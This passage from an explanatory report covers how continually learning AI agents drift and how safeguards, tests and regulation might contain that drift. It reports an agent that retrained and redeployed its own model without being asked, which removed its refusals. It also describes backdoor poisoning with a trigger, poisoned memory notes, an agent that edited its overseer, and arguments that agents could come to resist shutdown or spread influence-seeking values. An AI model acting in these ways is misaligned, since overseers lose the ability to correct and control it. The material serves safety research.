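*Workflow.* A program rearranged the steps of a coding agent to improve its test scores. The agent's refusal rate for malicious code requests fell from 46.3% to 6.3%. The new workflow made several attempts and combined them, which can reduce refusals by itself. If an agent refuses on 46% of attempts, makes three independent attempts per request, and prefers any solution to a refusal, it will refuse only about 10% of requests.

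Three of these four kinds of change don't alter the weights, so an agent can drift even if its model is frozen. The comparisons are closer to continual learning than a single fine-tuning run on outside data would be, because the agents learned from their own activity. But before-and-after tests can't show whether the damage would level off or keep growing.

### An agent that retrains itself unasked

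Some agents have changed their own weights even though they weren't designed to learn. *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, published in September 2026 by the AI security lab Irregular, describes controlled experiments with a coding agent on routine maintenance work. The agent had to fix an application after users complained that it gave wrong answers to certain queries. The same open-weight model powered the application and the agent. Without being told to train or replace a model, the agent fine-tuned this one instead of changing the application's code. It then deployed the new version, so future instances of the agent would run on it as well.

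In another experiment, the researchers trained the model to refuse questions about some fictional companies, then told the agent that the application refused too many questions. The agent retrained the model, and the refusals disappeared. TechRadar's *Irregular AI lab spots agents switching models without humans instruction* adds that a retrained model could repeat private details from its training data without being shown them again. The researchers had planted these details, which included a fake access key and a home address.

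The agent started the update, chose the data and accepted the result, so people controlled almost nothing except the original request. At that point in its work, the agent treated the refusals as another fault to repair. The experiments gave it access to the weights, the training tools and a way to deploy the new model, and an agent that lacks any of these can't do the same. The researchers expect agents outside the laboratory to find similar workarounds as they become more capable.

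### Poisoned lessons

An agent that learns from the people and documents it encounters can also learn from an attacker. An attacker can plant training examples that create a *backdoor*, which makes a model behave in a chosen way whenever a certain trigger appears. In *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), Clarke and colleagues found that a few poisoned examples can have a stronger effect when they are mixed with thousands of good ones.

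In one experiment, the poisoned examples were lists of numbers with a trigger, and the hidden trait was answering in German. A model trained only on these lists never answered in German. Adding similar clean lists, without the trigger or the trait, created the backdoor, and adding more of them to the same poisoned lists strengthened it. In a training set of fixed size, the effect was strongest with a mixture of poisoned and clean examples and nearly absent when all were of one kind. Unrelated clean data weakened the effect but didn't eliminate it.

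Clarke and colleagues suggest an explanation based on a simple regression. Suppose a model can attribute the trait to the task, with weight $a$, or to the trigger, with weight $b$, and prefers small weights. If the task is three times as prominent as the trigger, training on poisoned examples alone amounts to

$$\min_{a,b}\; a^2 + b^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad 3a + b = 1$$

The solution is $a = 0.3$ and $b = 0.1$, so the trigger accounts for only a tenth of the effect. Clean examples, which show the task without the trait, add the condition $3a = 0$. This forces $b$ to be 1, so the trigger accounts for the whole effect.

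A working agent gets a constant supply of clean, similar examples from its ordinary tasks. An attacker who can slip a few corrections into a shared coding assistant's training might therefore not need to supply the clean examples that dilute them. Clarke and colleagues tested only single fine-tuning runs on small models, so this remains a conjecture for agents that learn continually. The evidence on attacks through written memory is more direct. Wu and colleagues planted notes that usually misled agents that didn't check where their notes came from.

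### Could an agent revise its own goals?

The remaining arguments are more speculative. An agent on a long assignment has to decide which subgoals are worth pursuing, and some researchers expect it to come to question its main goals too. It might notice that its instructions conflict, or that they don't cover a new situation. Unlike a chatbot without memory, an agent that learns can store its conclusion and build on it the next day.

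Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, calls one form this could take *value systematization*, in which an agent comes to see its earlier values as special cases of a simpler and broader one. The coding assistant might start with separate habits of fixing bugs, making backups and avoiding outages, then conclude that they all serve the aim of keeping the software running. That aim would give it a reason to resist a programmer who wants to shut the software down. People revise their values this way too, sometimes for the better, so the concern is that nobody can predict where the revision will lead.

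The argument may rest on too strong an assumption, because an agent can reflect on means without reflecting on ends. For example, it can compare two ways to fix a bug without asking whether the program should exist. Developers can also train it to accept its instructions as given. The reply is that a subgoal is both a means and an end, so an agent that is good at questioning subgoals already has the skill to question its other goals, though it may not use the skill that way.

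An incident at OpenAI suggests that an agent can write down a new goal without adopting it. According to Astera's *Модель OpenAI сама добавляла инструкции об отказе от ограничений*, a Russian news report, the company found 27 cases in one training run where a research model added stray instructions to summaries of its own work. In one, the model wrote that it should not obey corporations or governments and could decide for itself when to refuse users. It didn't follow this instruction when it continued the task, and OpenAI found no later change in behaviour linked to it. OpenAI attributed the stray instructions to a technical fault, which it has since fixed.

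Good initial training may also last. Some people, including Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI developers' safety efforts, saw hope in emergent misalignment, because if a few bad lessons can make a model broadly bad, a few good ones might make it broadly good. An OpenAI experiment reported by The Decoder (*OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models*) supports this. A small share of training on traits such as truthfulness improved a model on 44 of 53 benchmarks, and harmful fine-tuning then did less damage to it than to a model without this training. In a toy model by the research group Geodesic (*Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*), training tends to strengthen dispositions that are already common at the start. That would help an agent with good initial values keep them, but it would also entrench a flaw its developers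 had missed.

Explaining values to a model may make them last longer than demonstrating them does. The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why* describes a study in which a 32-billion-weight model first read invented documents about the reasons for its intended values. Its rate of harmful actions in scenarios where it faced shutdown fell from 54% to 7%. The researchers had not tested whether the improvement survives reinforcement learning or months of updates while the agent works.

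### Values that spread through shared memory

When many copies of an agent share a memory or a set of weight updates, one copy's conclusions, including false ones such as the note about bulk uploads, can reach all the others. In *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values*, Alex Mallen argues that values might spread too, and that a desire for lasting influence has an advantage. A copy with that desire would write notes that encourage it in its successors, while a copy that wants only to finish today's task has no reason to influence them. Values of this kind could therefore become common even if they start out rare, and Mallen considers most of them dangerous.

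Chatbot personas have already spread in a similar way through people. Adele Lopez's *The Rise of Parasitic AI* documents personas that persuaded users to share the prompts that produce them. If agents shared memory, a persona could spread without having to persuade a user.

A practical lesson is easier to pass on than a value, however. If the lesson is that a bank customer must confirm a new address, the next agent knows exactly what to do. A note to seek influence conflicts with the agent's training, and the agent may ignore it, as OpenAI's model did. People can also delete such a note more easily than they can remove a value from shared weights. But text is easy to copy. If everything an agent has learned is stored in files, it can pass its character to another copy of the same model without access to the weights.

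## Keeping a learning agent within tested limits

Before a company releases a coding assistant, testers may ask it to write malware and confirm that it refuses. The result holds until the next version comes out if the model stays frozen, but if the assistant learns from its users, the result describes only the version that the testers saw. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative writes that an evaluation of a learning assistant has a half-life, because every conversation can move the assistant a little further from the version tested.

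Testing again after each update only partly solves this. An assistant that learns from every conversation also learns from the tests, and it may get better at passing them without becoming safer. Testers can avoid this by switching learning off during the test and hiding the results from the agent. Each test still costs money, and the total is highest if every user has a separate version. Even a frozen model is hard to test. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) states that tests can't yet rule out a given harmful behaviour, and that some models recognise a test and act differently.

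### Evaluating trajectories

Pacchiardi and colleagues want testers to study how a learning agent can change, as well as how it behaves at release. They call the path of its behaviour over time a trajectory.

Before release, testers would run many copies of the agent through long simulated histories. Some histories would follow a script, which could include attempts to corrupt the agent. In others, simulated users would react to the agent's actions, or the agent would pick its own next task. At regular intervals, the testers would pause the learning and measure each copy's abilities and tendencies. If 30 of 1,000 copies ended up with weak refusals after ordinary work, the testers could estimate the risk at 3% and look for what those 30 histories had in common.

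After release, a monitor would forecast each agent's future test results. It learns from examples in the simulated histories, each of which pairs an agent's state and its next experiences with the test results that followed. For example, the monitor might estimate a 20% chance that a customer's assistant will show weak refusals within a month, based on its current state and the work it is about to do. The company could then pause the learning before that happens.

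Using a monitor to keep a learning agent within tested limits is still mostly a proposal. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite the example of a monitor that predicts how a model's behaviour changes within a single session. They also describe two obstacles that may be fundamental.

The first is sensitivity to small initial differences, which also limits weather forecasts. Suppose the gap between two nearly identical agents doubles every ten sessions. A gap of 0.001 then grows to 1 in about 100 sessions. Measuring the starting state ten times more precisely extends the forecast by only 33 sessions.

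The other obstacle is that an agent may settle into any of several stable patterns, depending on its history. An assistant that first tries bulk upload when the server is down may avoid the function from then on, whereas one that first tries it when the server is working keeps using it. If the server always works in the simulation, the testers never see an assistant learn to avoid bulk upload. However many histories turn out well in testing, another could still end badly, and an attacker can look for the ones that the testers missed.

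Developers could choose learning rules whose effects are easier to forecast. A *contractive* rule makes agents more alike when they have the same experiences. The simple tracking agent with a constant step size of 0.1 has a contractive rule. If two copies start with different estimates, only 0.5% of the difference remains after 50 shared readings. It is unclear whether such a rule could support everything a language-model agent needs to learn. Pacchiardi and colleagues also suggest circuit-breakers, which pause or reverse learning when the forecasts become unreliable. System M in Dupoux and colleagues' architecture would be a natural place for one, since it already turns learning on and off.

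*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) tests today's agents after they have learned, rather than only at release. The agents were personal assistants with frozen weights, but they could change their standing instructions, memory handling or tools. Each agent did five everyday jobs and learned from feedback. The researchers then switched learning off, gave the agent five safety tests, and compared it with a copy that had never learned. Learning raised the share of test tasks completed from 35.7% to 47.2%. However, the agents that had learned behaved unsafely in 316 of 720 tests, while the copies did so in none.

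The researchers had searched for tasks on which only the learning agent would fail, so these figures don't show how often agents fail in ordinary use. Across all the tasks they tried during the search, the failure rates were much closer, at 32% with learning and 24% without.

### Safeguards and their costs

Until forecasts of this kind work, developers have to rely on simpler safeguards.

| Safeguard | What it can catch | Main cost | Use on systems that learn |
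|---|---|---|---|
| Tests before each update | Failures that the tests cover | Testing every version | Cursor's Composer; a health assistant, in experiments |
| Staged release | Faults that early users notice | Delay, and several versions in service | Partial: Cursor compares versions on different users |
| Rollback | Harm discovered after release | Loss of good learning too | Agents that rewrite their own program |
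| Log of updates | The source of a change, afterwards | Storage and privacy | Small experiments |
| Limit on KL divergence | Large changes on protected cases | Blocked learning | Language-model updates; a small sensor model |
| Separate fixed and learning parts | Damage to the fixed part | Less of the agent can improve | Agents with a frozen model and notes |
| Readable memory | False or harmful notes | People's time | Many agents that keep notes |
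| Repeated character training | Erosion of intended traits | Computation, and possible loss of recent learning | Indirect evidence from separate training runs |
| Monitoring of internal features | Damage before it affects behaviour | Research that is still at an early stage | No mature method |

### Comparing each update with the right version

Suppose the coding assistant refuses 99% of harmful requests at release, and each of 200 updates lowers that rate by 0.1 percentage points. One test compares each version with the one before and allows a drop of up to one point. Every update passes, and the refusal rate falls 20 points to 79%. A second test allows the same drop but compares each version with the original checkpoint. It passes the first ten updates, which together lower the rate by exactly one point, and rejects the eleventh.

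Comparing neighbouring versions still helps find requests whose outcomes changed. *RADE* (2026) proposes measuring the share of requests whose outcome changes after an update, such as from a refusal to an answer. In the example, however, that share could be as low as 0.1% after each update.

The example also assumes perfect measurement. Reliably detecting a fall from 99% to 98% takes about 2,300 harmful requests for each version, and detecting a fall of 0.1 percentage points takes about 163,000. Comparing a version with the original therefore also takes fewer requests, because the accumulated change is larger.

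*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that damage to untested abilities can go unnoticed. A single overall score can also hide damage, for example when an assistant gets two points better at fixing bugs and two points worse at refusing harmful requests. Chishti and Oyinloye (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, recommend a separate pass mark for each kind of risk, and found that targeted tests exposed declines that overall scores missed. For regulated software, *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends running a fixed set of tests, including earlier failures, automatically whenever the model, the instructions or the main documents change, to check for problems such as weakened refusals. Screening the training data can't replace these tests, because harmful data can pass the screen.

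*Safe Personal RSI* (2026) describes a procedure for testing each proposed change to the instructions of Kicker, a personal health assistant. A new version had to stay below a fixed ceiling on risk, do no worse than the current version, and be useful enough. If no version passed, the old instructions stayed in use. In trials of two deliberately risky changes on three models, the procedure rejected 20 of 21 attempts, 12 for risk and eight for lack of benefit. On one model, adopting the changes directly would have raised the rate of violations from 15% to 28% or 39%. Because the changes were meant to be bad, the result doesn't show how many good ones the procedure would reject.

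Such a gate protects little if the agent can edit it, as SICA could edit its overseer. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2026) therefore recommends putting the gate where the agent cannot change it. It also recommends testing whether each version still responds to correction, by giving it a fixed set of corrections and measuring how much it improves on related cases. In a toy experiment, further training hardly changed a model's accuracy, but the same corrections then helped it 12% less. That difference was small compared with the variation in the results, so the experiment illustrates the idea but does not establish it.

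### Limits on divergence

A limit on KL divergence applies to any change in a model's answers on a set of protected cases, so nobody has to specify which changes would be bad. Ariq and Shahid (2026), in *Certified Behavioral Retention for Continual Adaptation with Held-Out Anchors*, apply the limit after training. Their method mixes the current weights $\theta$ with the proposed weights $\hat\theta$,

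$$\theta(\alpha) = (1-\alpha)\,\theta + \alpha\,\hat\theta$$

and accepts the largest tested $\alpha$ for which

$$\max_{z \in A} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid z)\,\|\,\pi_{\theta(\alpha)}(\cdot \mid z)\big) \le \epsilon$$

Here $A$ is the set of protected cases, which the training never uses, and $\epsilon$ is the budget. The method uses the largest change across these cases because an average could hide a sharp change in one.

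This formula compares each version with its predecessor, so it has the same weakness as the first test in the refusal example. Ariq and Shahid point out that acceptable changes can add up and recommend regular comparison with a fixed reference. Adding up the divergences between successive versions doesn't solve the problem, because KL divergence grows roughly with the square of a small change. If the only choice is between refusing and complying, the divergences for the 200 updates sum to about 0.0016, but the final version diverges from the original by 0.19. The company has to measure directly from the original checkpoint, just as *Drift-Constrained Optimization* (2026) measures drift from a fixed reference model.

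KL divergence is also a crude measure of safety. If an assistant refuses a request 99% of the time, a divergence limit of 0.05 would let the refusal rate fall to about 92%. *STABLE* (2025) applied limits to successive updates of a language model, shrinking or rejecting updates that exceeded them, and found that updates with similar divergence could leave the model with different accuracy. Developers can instead penalise divergence during training, as the makers of Palmyra x6 did. In the *Palmyra x6 Technical Report* (2026), they say they expect this to limit changes in refusals too, but haven't verified it. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) describes a limit on the loss of safety itself. Measuring that loss during training takes a lot of computation, because the model must be tested under many small changes to its weights.

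### Staged release, rollback and logs

Casper and Mindermann compare field tests of AI with drug trials, which start small and controlled and then widen. A small first stage can miss rare faults. If 1,000 users do ten tasks each, a fault that occurs in one task out of 10,000 has a 63% chance of appearing at least once, and somebody still has to recognise it. Staging is also harder when every user's assistant learns separately, because no two users have the same update. A company can introduce the learning method gradually, but the early users' results may not predict what later users' assistants will learn.

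When a fault does get through, rollback returns the agent to an earlier state. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes MOSS, a system for agents that rewrite their own program. MOSS asks the user to approve a new version and can restore the old one if the new one fails its checks. If an agent also learns through notes and weights, the company has to save the program, notes and weights together. If a fault enters at update 40 and somebody notices it at update 60, going back to checkpoint 39 removes the fault but also everything the agent learned in the 20 later updates. Rollback also can't undo actions such as sending an email or deleting a file.

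The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposes keeping a log of what the agent learned. This would help the company find the faulty update and repeat the good ones. Ariq and Shahid's method keeps such a log, including the size of each accepted change and the protected case it affected most. But a log of training conversations shows only what the network was trained on, not what it learned, and may also contain confidential material.

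### Fixed parts and readable memory

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative also suggests putting safety behaviour in a part of the system that doesn't learn. An ordinary network has no such part, though an agent with a frozen model and written notes does. Even so, the agents in SEABench became less safe although their weights never changed.

A fixed program outside the model can enforce some limits whatever the agent learns, for instance by blocking an email the user hasn't authorised. These programs need testing too. When the Kicker team tried to write an email draft with read-only permission, their system passed the request on, and only the simulated mail provider rejected it.

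Readable memory lets people find and delete a bad note, but deleting one entry may not be enough. The Kicker team deleted a travel itinerary from the assistant's memory and confirmed it was gone. The itinerary was back after 11 idle minutes, because the system still had the original material and could extract it again. The system also has a more thorough way to forget a subject, which this experiment didn't test.

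Harmful lessons can also be hidden in tools. One agent in SEABench wrote a tool that removed private details only when asked to. Das and colleagues built a monitor that reads an agent's reasoning before the agent's answer goes out. It caught 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught about 90% of the harmful outputs in tests of instructions and memory, but only 55% in tests of tools, where the reasoning could look harmless.

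### Repeated character training and internal monitoring

Character training teaches a model traits such as honesty and care for its users. A company could repeat it after every few updates, much as replay repeats old examples to preserve a skill. Suppose an agent's refusal rate starts at 99% and each update lowers it by 0.1 percentage points. If a session after every tenth update restores the lost point, the rate stays between 98% and 99%. But the agent might recover only on requests like those used in the training, so testers would need to use different requests. The sessions could also overwrite something useful the agent has just learned.

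The evidence for this is indirect. In the OpenAI experiment on beneficial traits, a model trained for those traits was less affected by later harmful fine-tuning, but the experiment didn't repeat the training over months of updates. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) tries to make the first round of safety training last by preparing the model for later fine-tuning that stays within a limited KL divergence.

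Testers could also look inside the network. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative compares this to checking that a car's brakes are still connected while its engine rebuilds itself. If researchers knew which 50 internal features produce refusals, they could check them after every batch of updates and might find damage before the agent's answers changed. But current methods describe a network that isn't changing, and researchers have no mature way to follow its features as it learns. Even if the features stayed intact, the network might learn to bypass them.

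### How the law treats systems that change

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative argues that AI regulation assumes a clear line between developing a system and using it. The European Union's AI Act and United States medical device law both make some allowance for systems that continue to change while in use.

A manufacturer usually needs new authorisation from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a significant change to a medical device. A law passed in December 2022 lets the FDA approve a *predetermined change control plan* along with the device, and the manufacturer can then make the planned changes without a new application. Under the FDA's guidance for AI devices, finalised in December 2024 and reissued in August 2025, the plan should include a description of the changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks.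 The guidance covers changes that software makes automatically, including changes that differ from one device to another. For example, the maker of a heart monitor might plan to retrain it on new recordings and install the new version only if it detects a stated share of irregular heartbeats. Using the monitor to diagnose a different disease would normally require a new application.

The EU AI Act requires providers to show that a high-risk system, such as one that assesses people's creditworthiness, complies before release and again after a "substantial modification". Under Article 43, changes to a high-risk system that continues to learn don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and documented them for the first assessment. Article 15 also requires developers of such systems to reduce the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. Most high-risk rules were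 originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring, and to August 2028 at the latest for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Both approaches suit a lender that retrains the same model on new repayment records. They are harder to apply to an agent that chooses its own lessons, because nobody can list those lessons in advance. A plan could instead specify tests that every version must pass, although it is uncertain whether regulators would accept this for a general-purpose agent. The plan would need to compare each version with a fixed reference, because comparing it only with the previous version would allow the 20-point fall in refusals.

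### Do strict limits remove the benefit of learning?

Limits can block much of the benefit of learning. Ariq and Shahid tested their method on a small model that recognises six physical activities from phone sensors and learns from five groups of people in turn.

| Method | Final accuracy | Average forgetting, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| No learning after the first group | 84.4% | 0.00 |
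| Divergence budget of 0.02 | 86.2% | 0.02 |
| Divergence budget of 0.05 | 88.5% | 0.00 |
| No limit | 93.0% | 1.01 |
| Replay, no limit | 93.2% | 0.85 |

The looser budget prevented one point of forgetting but also more than half of the possible gain, which is a bad tradeoff if accuracy is all that matters.

Demanding strong evidence can be just as restrictive. Cai and colleagues generated 288 candidate updates to the program around a language model, and their validation approved two. Later tests suggested that about a third had met the target, though with wide margins of error. When the researchers ran more tests, one rejected update proved to be an improvement. Better testing could therefore recover some of the lost benefit without loosening the limits, but Cai and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the number of test runs needed grows at least in inverse proportion to the room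 left for improvement. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, recommend regression tests, staged release and rollback for agents that change themselves, and accept that this slows improvement.

The objection is weaker when the limits apply only to behaviour that should stay the same. Suppose the coding assistant calls a wrong function 90% of the time, and learning reduces this to 1%. The divergence on that request is about 3.8, far above a budget of 0.05, so a limit on every kind of request would block a correction that users want. A limit on refusals alone would let the assistant keep learning about the library each night, and would pause learning if refusals fell more than one point below their level at release. It would not protect any behaviour that the company had left off its list.
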